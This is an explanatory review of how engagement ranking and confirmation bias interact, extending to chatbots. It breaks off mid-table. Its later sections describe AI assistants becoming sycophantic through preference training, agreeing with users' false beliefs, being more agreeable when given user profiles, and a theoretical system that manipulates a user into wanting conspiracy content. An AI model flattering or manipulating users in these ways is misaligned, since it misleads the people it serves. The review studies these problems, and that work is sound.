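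According to the same paper, Haroon and colleagues ran a longer experiment that nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. Here too, the nudges changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### What the difference between on and off means for the three views

The results from switching X's algorithm on partly support the view that the algorithm is the main cause, because the ordinary ranking changed people's opinions without any slant added for the experiment. But the effect was only about 0.12 standard deviations, and it appeared mainly among people who already leaned in the direction of the change or had no party. For Democrats, the slant again went against their existing views, the opposite of what a filter bubble would do.

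Switching the algorithm off for weeks changed neither people's opinions nor the accounts they followed. But the results from switching it on show that ranking can affect which accounts people follow, so the first result supports the view that users' choices are the main cause less than it first seems to. This also strengthens the objection that the YouTube subscriptions may also be an effect of ranking.

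Users' choices about whom to follow still mattered on X. The algorithm promoted both liberal and conservative activists, but only the conservative ones gained significantly more followers.

These results best fit the view that the two biases reinforce each other, but they show only one cycle of feedback. If people follow a few new accounts in the first weeks and then stop, their feeds change once and stay changed, whereas some feedback models predict that the change keeps growing. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey after seven weeks which of these is happening.

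The opinions may also have lasted in people's memory, regardless of what their feeds later showed. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky may go on distrusting him without seeing another post about him. In that case, unfollowing every new account would not change that opinion.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on for people with chronological feeds and, after seven weeks, randomly dividing them into three groups. The first would keep the algorithm, the second would return to the chronological feed with all their new follows, and the third would return to it with their original list of accounts. If opinions went back only in the third group, the new follows would explain why the effect persisted. If they went back in both the second and third groups, the effect would depend on continued use of the algorithm.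 If they went back in neither, it would no longer depend on the feed. Surveys every few weeks would also show whether opinions in the first group levelled off or kept changing.

Such a study would need about 2,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half the size of the original effect. That is roughly four times as many as Gauthier and colleagues had in each of their two chronological groups. Only a quarter of X users are on the chronological feed, so filling three groups from them would mean screening about 30,000 active users.

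New users of a platform would be even more informative, because they have no follow list or earlier feed that an algorithm could have shaped. Researchers could assign them to a feed when they sign up, so that different kinds of people don't end up choosing different feeds. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out in Science Media Centre Spain's article that the study of X included only people who already used it often, so it provides no information about new users. A trial with new users would have to last for months, because they take time to build up a follow list.

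A platform could easily run these trials, but according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), platforms rarely collaborate with outside researchers on such experiments. Researchers could work without the platform's help by using a browser extension, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. The extension could record whom a person follows at the start and later hide posts from every account added since, restoring the old feed without asking the person to unfollow anyone.

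## Whether clicks show what users want

X's engagement ranking changed some people's opinions and which accounts they followed. Whether that is a problem depends partly on whether the feed gave those people what they wanted. If clicks and likes show what people want, a company that ranks by them is serving its users, and critics have to explain why users should see less of what they choose. But clicks may also come from habits and biases that users would reject if they thought about them, in which case the ranking learns those too.

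### Behaviour as evidence of preference

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) contrast "revealed" preferences, which economists infer from people's choices, with "normative" ones, meaning what people would rationally prefer. They argue that behaviour reveals normative preferences only when psychological bias does not drive it. If someone opens alarming headlines out of habit, a system trained on clicks will learn to predict those clicks and supply more alarming headlines. Better data will make its predictions more accurate without correcting this. Engineers who test the system against later clicks will find that it works well, even if the person would rationally prefer fewer such headlines.

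Context can change behaviour without changing what people want. Workers may save more for retirement if contributions come out of future raises rather than present income. An algorithm would infer that people like saving if it were trained on data from the first arrangement, and that they do not if it were trained on data from the second.

People also choose differently in the moment than they do in advance. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lighter shows that the algorithm recommends. Morewedge and colleagues call the desires behind the advance choices "shoulds" and those behind the in-the-moment choices "wants", and point out that algorithms mostly observe wants. Correcting clicks for exposure does not solve this problem, because the corrected figure still measures what people open when they see it.

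An experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks has been cited as evidence that some use is habitual. Afterwards, these people used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being. The results fit the habit explanation, but some people may have found other pastimes while they were away.

### Films chosen in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, applied the argument to favouritism towards one's own group, which psychologists find is stronger in quick, automatic choices than in slow ones. In their model, the chance that a user clicks on a post is

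P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if it comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the user's own, and b is the bias, which is larger for quick choices. Suppose u is 1 for two posts, one from each group. The user clicks on the own-group post 73% of the time. The chance for the other post is 71% if b is 0.1 and 67% if b is 0.3. A ranking based on clicks would put the own-group post first, although the user values both equally.

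(The formula goes wrong for anything people choose less than half the time. In that case u is negative, so the bias raises the click rate instead of lowering it. Subtracting the bias from u would avoid this without changing the argument.)

Ranking can also magnify a small bias, because an algorithm predicts from the features it can observe and averages over everything else. Suppose click rates are, on average, one percentage point higher for own-group posts than for out-group posts. Within each group, click rates vary with a standard deviation of one point for reasons the algorithm can observe and five points for reasons it cannot. Ranking by true click rates would put a random own-group post above a random out-group post 56% of the time, while ranking by predicted click rates would do so 76% of the time.

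To test the theory, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a set of 42, each with a real review and the name of a stranger who supposedly recommended it. The researchers randomly assigned the names, which suggested different races and genders. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while in the other they had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men.

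The researchers trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, then used both to rank films for the same set of other participants. The table shows the advantage of recommendations from a person's own group.

| | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people's choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| First experiment, algorithm's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
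| Second experiment, people's choices | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Second experiment, algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment's results fit the theory but are not conclusive. Judging by the reported significance levels, each figure for people's choices has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the 1.7-point difference between them could be due to chance.

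The second experiment is harder to interpret. Neither group of white men showed statistically significant favouritism. The rushed group showed slightly less than the other, yet the algorithm trained on the rushed group's choices was more biased. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that algorithms can show bias too small to detect in the choices they were trained on. Magnification explains how a small bias can become a large one, but not why the smaller bias produced the larger effect. An algorithm can also magnify chance patterns in its training data.

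Agan (2025) registered two larger versions of the experiment, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each. One cuts the time for rushed choices to one minute. The design can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried choices, which is larger than the difference the first experiment found. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

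### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues also compared two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks posts that people scroll past quickly, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. On all nine measures in a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more about friend suggestions than about posts, by 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations.

In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens on video calls while interviewers recorded the first 60 items in their News Feeds. Users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post, and interviewers noted the friend's apparent race. Among posts that users rated equally, those from their own racial group ranked 1.19 places higher. This shift was small in a list of 60, but it was enough to rank own-group posts in the lowest quarter of users' ratings above other groups' posts in the second-lowest quarter.

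Friend suggestions showed no detectable favouritism towards the user's own group among the 436 users whose suggestions the interviewers recorded. The 95% interval excluded an advantage of more than 0.19 places. A study of 200 people in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, had similar results. There, News Feed favoured the user's own group by 1.11 places and friend suggestions favoured it by about 0.2 places, though the interval for friend suggestions extended to 0.84.

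For 104 of the American users, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Posts from users' own racial group made up 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. The ratings suggest that users did not want this imbalance, and that the ranking gave them part of it anyway. Data on exposure and engagement alone could not have shown whether they wanted it.

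Participants seem unlikely to have hidden favouritism from the interviewer, because they would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts, and none of the 50 people whom the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race. A more serious problem is that the News Feed and friend-suggestion algorithms differ in much more than how quickly people choose. The ratings differed too, because for friend suggestions people rated how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted to add them. The comparison is consistent with the theory, but it cannot show that quick choices caused the favouritism in News Feed.

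### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one in their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. Users rated the posts chosen for engagement only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts chosen for engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological feed.

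Twitter had found in internal tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political posts, the preferences users showed through their behavior conflicted with the ones they stated. Anger may be one reason. Political posts chosen for engagement expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and made readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's 20 or so posts as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement feed, this one contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups.

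Ranking posts by what users said they wanted removed much of what upset them, including opposing views. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer posts from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed and the engagement feed did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

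On Facebook, by contrast, the posts people said they wanted came from their own racial group less often than the posts they saw did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case giving people time to think would not remove it. However, their pool of posts was small, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

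The researchers avoided the problem with a small change to the rule. When several posts had the same score, they chose the ones without hostility towards the other side instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side, but it added a judgement about hostility that users had not expressed in their ratings.

### Opinions about feeds in general

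Researchers can also ask people which kind of feed they prefer. A 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets the poll as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. It is equally possible that people who like algorithmic feeds use social media more. Age may also explain some of the pattern. In a YouGov poll from January 2025, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, and 43% of them spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of older adults.

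Heavy use is also weak evidence of approval. Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026) reports a survey in which social media and smartphones were among the areas where people most often felt they lacked self-control, along with saving money, exercise and diet.

The wording of the question matters too. In an earlier YouGov poll that asked about each system separately, 76% of Americans called chronological order a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. Behavior is no easier to interpret. Most participants in the experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed, but many may never have considered changing the default.

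### The case for trusting choices

Stated preferences can be aspirational. People may add titles to their Netflix watch lists because they would like to be the kind of viewer who watches them, but choose something they enjoy more after work. Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge that someone may value news about the economy but have energy only for sport or entertainment by the end of the day. In *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (2024), Morewedge concedes that a system tuned entirely to what people think they should choose could destroy demand.

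Clicks can reveal tastes that people did not know they had. People often cannot explain their preferences, and their descriptions tend to be coarse. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender with 698 users, found that the category people read most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, but stated interests missed much of the wider variation in their clicks. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so a system that relied on surveys would have to guess most people's wishes from other people's answers.

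Studies of the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with can assume that the stated preference is the real one. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults scrolled through eight posts for one minute, and also divided ten coins among types of content according to what they wanted to see. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type at most one coin. They would not have counted someone who gave serious news five coins and then ignored it, although that would suggest the coins misrepresented what the person wanted.

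Overriding people's choices is also open to objection, even when those choices are biased. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that deferring to choices does little about people's mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction requires an assumption about what is good for all of them. They propose algorithms that help each person work out what they would want on reflection. This is less paternalistic in principle, but such algorithms can also influence the conclusions people reach.

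Another option is to let people choose the kind of feed they get, without changing how their individual clicks are treated. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a provision on algorithms in November 2026, after a campaign to make recommendations opt-in. The same campaigners now want this in Britain. An opt-in rule changes the default, so it could have a large effect even if few people feel strongly about it. It may do less for existing users, because the accounts they follow already reflect years of recommendations.

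Companies can also keep measuring behaviour, but for longer. Morewedge reports that when Meta limited Facebook's notifications to the most relevant ones, visits fell at first but later recovered and grew. In a shorter test, the change would have looked like a failure. Still, more visits in the long run could reflect either satisfaction or a stronger habit.

### What each signal gets wrong about confirmation bias

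A system that learns from clicks and replies can mistake a bias for an interest, or an objection for a wish to see more. A worried coffee drinker who opens one warning about coffee after another may be looking for confirmation that it is harmful, or may have a heart condition and need to know the risks, but the clicks are the same in both cases. On X, people's angry replies brought them more of what they objected to.

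Ratings give people time to think, but that may not remove confirmation bias. Someone who is more critical of articles they disagree with will sincerely rate them as worse. (Ratings of this kind are also one cause of sycophancy in AI assistants, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them.) The problem may be limited to subjects people have taken sides on. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments on caffeine and ageing, people rated broader search results as no less useful or relevant than narrow ones.

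People give more open-minded answers to general questions. In YouGov's January 2025 poll, 48% of Americans said social media companies have a responsibility to expose users to diverse perspectives, and 27% said they do not. A person can sincerely believe companies have this responsibility and still reject each opposing post when it appears. Researchers also can't simply ask people how biased they are. Few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they had worded a search to confirm a belief, even though their wording tended to favor that belief.

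Agan and colleagues propose estimating the bias by comparing different signals of what users want. A platform could survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want, then adjust everyone's ranking accordingly. Without a survey, it could compare a quick action, such as pausing on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as sharing it.

Suppose people pause on agreeable posts 10 percentage points more often than on opposing ones, and share them 6 points more often. If real preference affects both actions equally and sharing carries half as much bias as pausing, the 4-point difference is half the bias in pausing, so that bias is 8 points and the real preference for agreeable posts is 2 points. But if sharing carries no bias, the real preference is 6 points, and if it carries three-quarters as much as pausing, the real preference is −6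 points, meaning people would rather see opposing posts. The platform would therefore need a good estimate of how biased sharing, the slower action, is relative to pausing, which is close to what it was trying to find out.

The method also assumes that bias weakens as people deliberate. That is plausible for snap judgements about a stranger's name. If people favour their own political side as much in their ratings as in their clicks, the two signals will match, and the platform will estimate the bias as zero.

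## Why assistants built to serve a request can miss the interaction

A feed has to infer what people want from clicks and pauses, while people tell an assistant what they want in words. But an assistant can still mistake a bias for a preference, because the wording of a request can carry the bias. An assistant that does exactly what the user asked then passes it on. For example, the worried coffee drinker might type "Why is coffee bad for my heart?" into a chatbot.

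### From a loaded question to a single answer

The question "Why is coffee bad for you?" presupposes that coffee is harmful, and a list of reasons answers it completely. But if the person wants to know whether to stop drinking coffee, the list gives them only the evidence against it. A patient whose cardiologist has already advised cutting down could ask the same question to find out why.

Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that language models tend to accept premises built into a question because they predict likely continuations, and the likely continuation of "Why is the theory X definitely true?" is an explanation of why it is true. Du offers no data, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide some support. They tested three small open models at successive stages of training, partly on 3,777 statements with built-in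 assumptions. Most of the models usually accepted the assumption, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

A page of search results lets the user choose what to read. In Wang and Liu's experiment, two-thirds of people opened results from both sides even when the ones they agreed with came first. A chatbot gives one answer, so an opposing view reaches the user only if the answer includes it or the user asks again. Du adds that earlier answers become part of the text the model builds on, so a premise used in an earlier answer becomes harder to dislodge as the conversation continues.

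### How training on ratings can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind the raters prefer. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices and then uses it to score the chatbot's answers.

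Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In its ideal form, the training reweights every possible answer by its reward, r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, the same factor that made the raw-click feed more one-sided in each round. If β is 5, it multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A model that used to agree 30% of the time would then agree 39% of the time with β at 1, or 76% with β at 5. A model that strongly favoured the correct answer before training, and agreed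 only 1% of the time, would reach 7% even with β at 5.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. If they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 1% of the time in a tenth, they prefer it 54% of the time overall. But the average reward gap slightly favours correction, because the gap in the tenth kind is larger than the other nine gaps combined.

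Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. The user's confirmation bias would then enter the reward directly.

In a test of how often rewards favour agreement, public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on 30% to 40% they gave the wrong incentive, scoring agreement higher on average. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it produced less.

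### How much of the agreement comes from raters

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needs correction or qualification. In the three sets of human ratings they examined, people preferred more agreeable answers more often than less agreeable ones. The gap, as a share of comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

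The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions, so its high figure fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, although the datasets also differ in subjects and instructions.

Yang and colleagues challenge the idea that raters are the main cause of sycophancy. The table averages their published scores for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A higher percentage means more sycophancy.

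| Behaviour | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's framing | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, other AI models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the raters' influence may have come through that data. Small models may also differ from the large ones that most people use.

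This limits what a change to preference training can achieve. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and return the model to agreeing 30% of the time. It would not remove the agreement the model had learned before preference training. The developer would also still need a reliable way to detect what the user believes and whether it is false.

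### When a well-meant rule rewards agreement

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, but the wording of the criteria can reintroduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and had a language model write a grading guide for each. Although their instructions did not mention sycophancy, the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

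They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with guides that emphasised each value and guides that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of answers with the first kind of guide and 36.9% with the second. The gap grew throughout training and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. A developer who asks for a supportive assistant may therefore get a slightly more agreeable one without intending to.

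In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite company accounts in which OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

### Memory and users who do not want to hear otherwise

Many assistants also keep notes about their users. After the question about coffee, an assistant might record that the user worries about caffeine and heart health, then add that note to the prompt when the user later asks about tea. The note would then shape the answer even though the new question did not mention that worry.

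Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit unwarranted agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Newer models have since superseded both. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase was only 3.9 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the user's profile from the message.

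The messages also varied in how receptive the user seemed to disagreement. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with the least receptive users, compared with 14.0% for the most receptive. If real conversations follow the same pattern, assistants least often correct the people who are least willing to reconsider. This is direct evidence that inappropriate agreement depends on the user's attitude, but the users were fictional, so it does not show how the answers would affect anyone's beliefs.

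### Why separate tests can miss the combination

An assistant can confirm everyone's view without favouring any view overall. Suppose 100 people think coffee is harmful and 100 think it is healthy. The assistant devotes 70% of its answers to harms for the first group and 30% for the second. The average is 50%, so the answers would look balanced in an audit that pooled them, and might also look balanced in an audit that used only neutral questions. Yet each group has read mostly what it already believed. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about training data. They argue that raters on both sides of an issue can reward agreement, so including both sides does not remove the bias.

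A psychologist who measured these people's confirmation bias with a fixed set of articles would also miss the problem, because the articles would not change in response to the reader. Holding one side fixed makes a test easier to interpret, but it prevents the two sides from influencing each other.

In *Beyond Isolation*, Nick von Felten (2025) argues that researchers should study algorithmic and human bias together, and calls cases where they strengthen or weaken each other "compound human-AI bias". To illustrate, von Felten asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, ending with "am I right?", and then asked the same about the left. When asked about the right, ChatGPT listed specific accusations, such as restricting voting rights, before giving the other side. When asked about the left, it mentioned the user's apparent frustration and asked for examples. A user who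 already distrusts the right might remember the accusations and forget the qualification.

That example gives one answer to each question and does not measure any readers, so it illustrates the hypothesis without testing it. Von Felten proposes next building a catalogue that matches biases to remedies, then running experiments. An earlier agenda, *BIASeD* by Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), selected 20 human biases that designers of AI systems should consider, but confirmation bias was not among them. Such a catalogue can suggest what to test, but finding an interaction requires varying the assistant's bias among people with different prior views.

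### The same gap in the theory of assistance

Alignment researchers have a formal model of an assistant that serves a person without knowing the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, now usually called an assistance game:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states and goals, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The human's goal is a parameter θ from the set Θ, and it never changes. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but only the human sees θ, so the robot has to infer it from the human's behaviour.

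In one example, the human makes two office items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each to signal a weak preference, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50, so cooperation gives the human a reason to teach the robot what they prefer.

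Now suppose another person picks paperclips out of habit, although θ is only 0.3. A robot that treats the choice as evidence of the person's goal makes 90 paperclips, worth 27, when 90 staples would have been worth 63. The theory allows for such a habit if the robot knows about it in advance. Otherwise, the robot may be unable to tell the habit from a preference. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour is not always enough to identify both their biases and their goals.

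The question about coffee raises another difficulty because the person's worry is a belief about the world. In the 2016 definition, both players see the state of the world, and the human's only private knowledge is the goal. The definition doesn't allow for a human who is wrong about coffee, so the robot can treat a loaded question only as evidence of what the human wants.

Recent work on assistance games still assumes that the person and the assistant share a goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes two players who optimise a shared reward function, and notes that earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also starts from a common objective. Chatbot developers do not train their products by solving these games, but an assistant that treats the request as the goal makes a similar assumption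 and does less to check it.

### When the assistant changes the goal

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed θ with a state of mind that can change and that the AI can influence. This state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it can represent the coffee drinker's worry.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw some. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 because his preferences have changed. For a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment, showing him the theories gains nothing over two steps but gains 100 over three, so over three steps it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Judging every step by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule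 would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. Bad influence also can't be identified from the mathematics alone, since the same numbers could describe a person who dislikes exercise until someone gets them to try it.

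They suggest that sycophancy can also arise this way. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher rating by persuading or flattering them as well as by being right. The coffee drinker may be more likely to approve of an answer that deepens their worry.

### Assistants that allow for a user's biases

An assistant could try to infer the user's bias along with their goal. De Peuter and Kaski built one that suggests actions, observes whether the user follows them, and updates its estimates of both. Some suggestions are useful partly because the user's reaction helps distinguish between possible goals and biases. An assistant answering the question about coffee could similarly ask whether a doctor had raised the subject.

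In one simulation, users planned a day trip from 100 attractions. About half of them had an anchoring bias that made them refuse any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred this bias produced significantly better trips than versions that assumed everyone had it or nobody did. In a second simulation, users managed stock and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. They scored 123.7 without help and 185.5 with the assistant, close to the 187.6 of a system that was given their goals and made every decision itself.

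These results show that the method works when the assistant has the right model of its users. All the users were simulated, and they followed the same general model of decision-making that the assistant used to interpret them. Inferring why someone asked about coffee would be much harder. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases.

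In *Effective but untrustworthy*, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025) tested whether an AI could offset a human bias by being biased in the opposite direction. They asked 512 people in Japan to judge whether an image, standing in for a medical scan, was "positive", meaning that dark tiles covered more than half of it. Participants judged 82 images alone, then with an AI's verdict, then alone again. The AI called an image "positive" when dark tiles covered more than 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% of it, depending on the group. Most people were biased towards "positive", so the 55% and 60% versions had the opposite bias.

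| AI's threshold | Average point at which people switched to "positive", with AI | Accuracy on hard images, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% (unbiased) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 49.2% | 70.2% |

The AI with the 55% threshold brought people closest to the correct switching point of 50%, but they were no more accurate with it than with the unbiased AI. The accuracy figures also make the opposing AIs look better than they are. The hard images had between 43% and 53% dark tiles, so most were negative, and both opposing AIs labeled them all negative. Always answering "negative" would have been right on seven out of ten hard images that had a correct answer.

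People trusted an AI more when it shared their bias. In the four biased groups, their switching points before they saw the AI correlated with their trust in it at 0.41 to 0.51. So people may stop consulting an assistant that often goes against their bias.

The more confident people are in a wrong belief, the further an AI's estimate must also lean the other way to correct them. Shirasuna and colleagues assume that people average their own estimate with the AI's, weighting each by one divided by its variance. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 5, an AI estimate of 40% moves someone from 60% to the correct 50%. If the person's standard deviation is only 2, the AI's estimate would have to be −12.5%, which is impossible. In this model, leaning the other way therefore cannot fully correct the people who most need correction.

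### Serving the request or correcting it

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to act as "thought partners" instead of deferring to people's choices or nudging everyone the same way. Their example is a classic question about an airline that has spent $9 million building a plane when it learns that a rival has built a better one. In the original study, 85% of students would have spent the last $1 million to finish the plane. GPT-4o, given the same problem, advised ignoring the money already spent. Ludwig and colleagues did not test whether this advice changes people's decisions. A textbook error is also easier to recognise than a one-sided worry about coffee.

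They also propose checking whether someone has thought a choice through by seeing if it survives new information and different framings. This could identify people who were swayed by the wording of a question. But a person with strong confirmation bias would also stick to their choice, so a choice could pass the test because the person is stubborn rather than because they reflected on it.

Assistants have good reasons to respect the request. Someone who asks why coffee is bad for the heart may be preparing one side of a debate, or may already know the other side. A biased person can still be right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count strong disagreement with a valid claim as a failure. On questions of value or faith, there may be no factual error for the assistant to correct.

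The case for correcting a premise is strongest when it is false and the person is about to act on it. An assistant can do this without guessing the person's motives by saying how strong the evidence of harm is and whom it applies to before listing the reasons. The patient whose cardiologist advised cutting down loses only a few seconds reading this. Users may not object, judging by the ratings of Leung and Urminsky's broad-answer chatbot, but their other ChatGPT experiment suggests that a caveat at the end would not be enough.

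## What experiments with chatbots and AI search have found

Few experiments have tested whether an assistant strengthens people's views more than a list of links does. To test this, researchers have to give similar people one or the other and then compare their beliefs. More experiments have compared one kind of chatbot with another, and some studies examine only the answers, not their effect on readers.

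### Chatbots compared with search engines

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, directly compared a chatbot with a conventional search engine in an experiment with 115 Americans. Each person gave an opinion on universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities (which limit their help to immigration authorities) or the cancellation of student debt, then made at least three searches and wrote a short essay. Forty people used the search engine and 75 used the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4. About half of the chatbot users had a version that linked to its sources, but the links made little difference. For each topic, every system drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 were against and 9 were neutral.

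The researchers classed each query by whether it fitted the person's prior view, and measured bias as

query bias = % of queries that fit the prior view − % that oppose it

Someone who enters two queries that fit their view, one that opposes it and one that is neutral scores 50% − 25% = 25%. In a second experiment, another 148 people used chatbots that the researchers had slanted towards or against each user's view by changing both the documents and the instructions. The table combines the two experiments. Its last row comes from two articles, one on each side, that everyone read after searching.

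| | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
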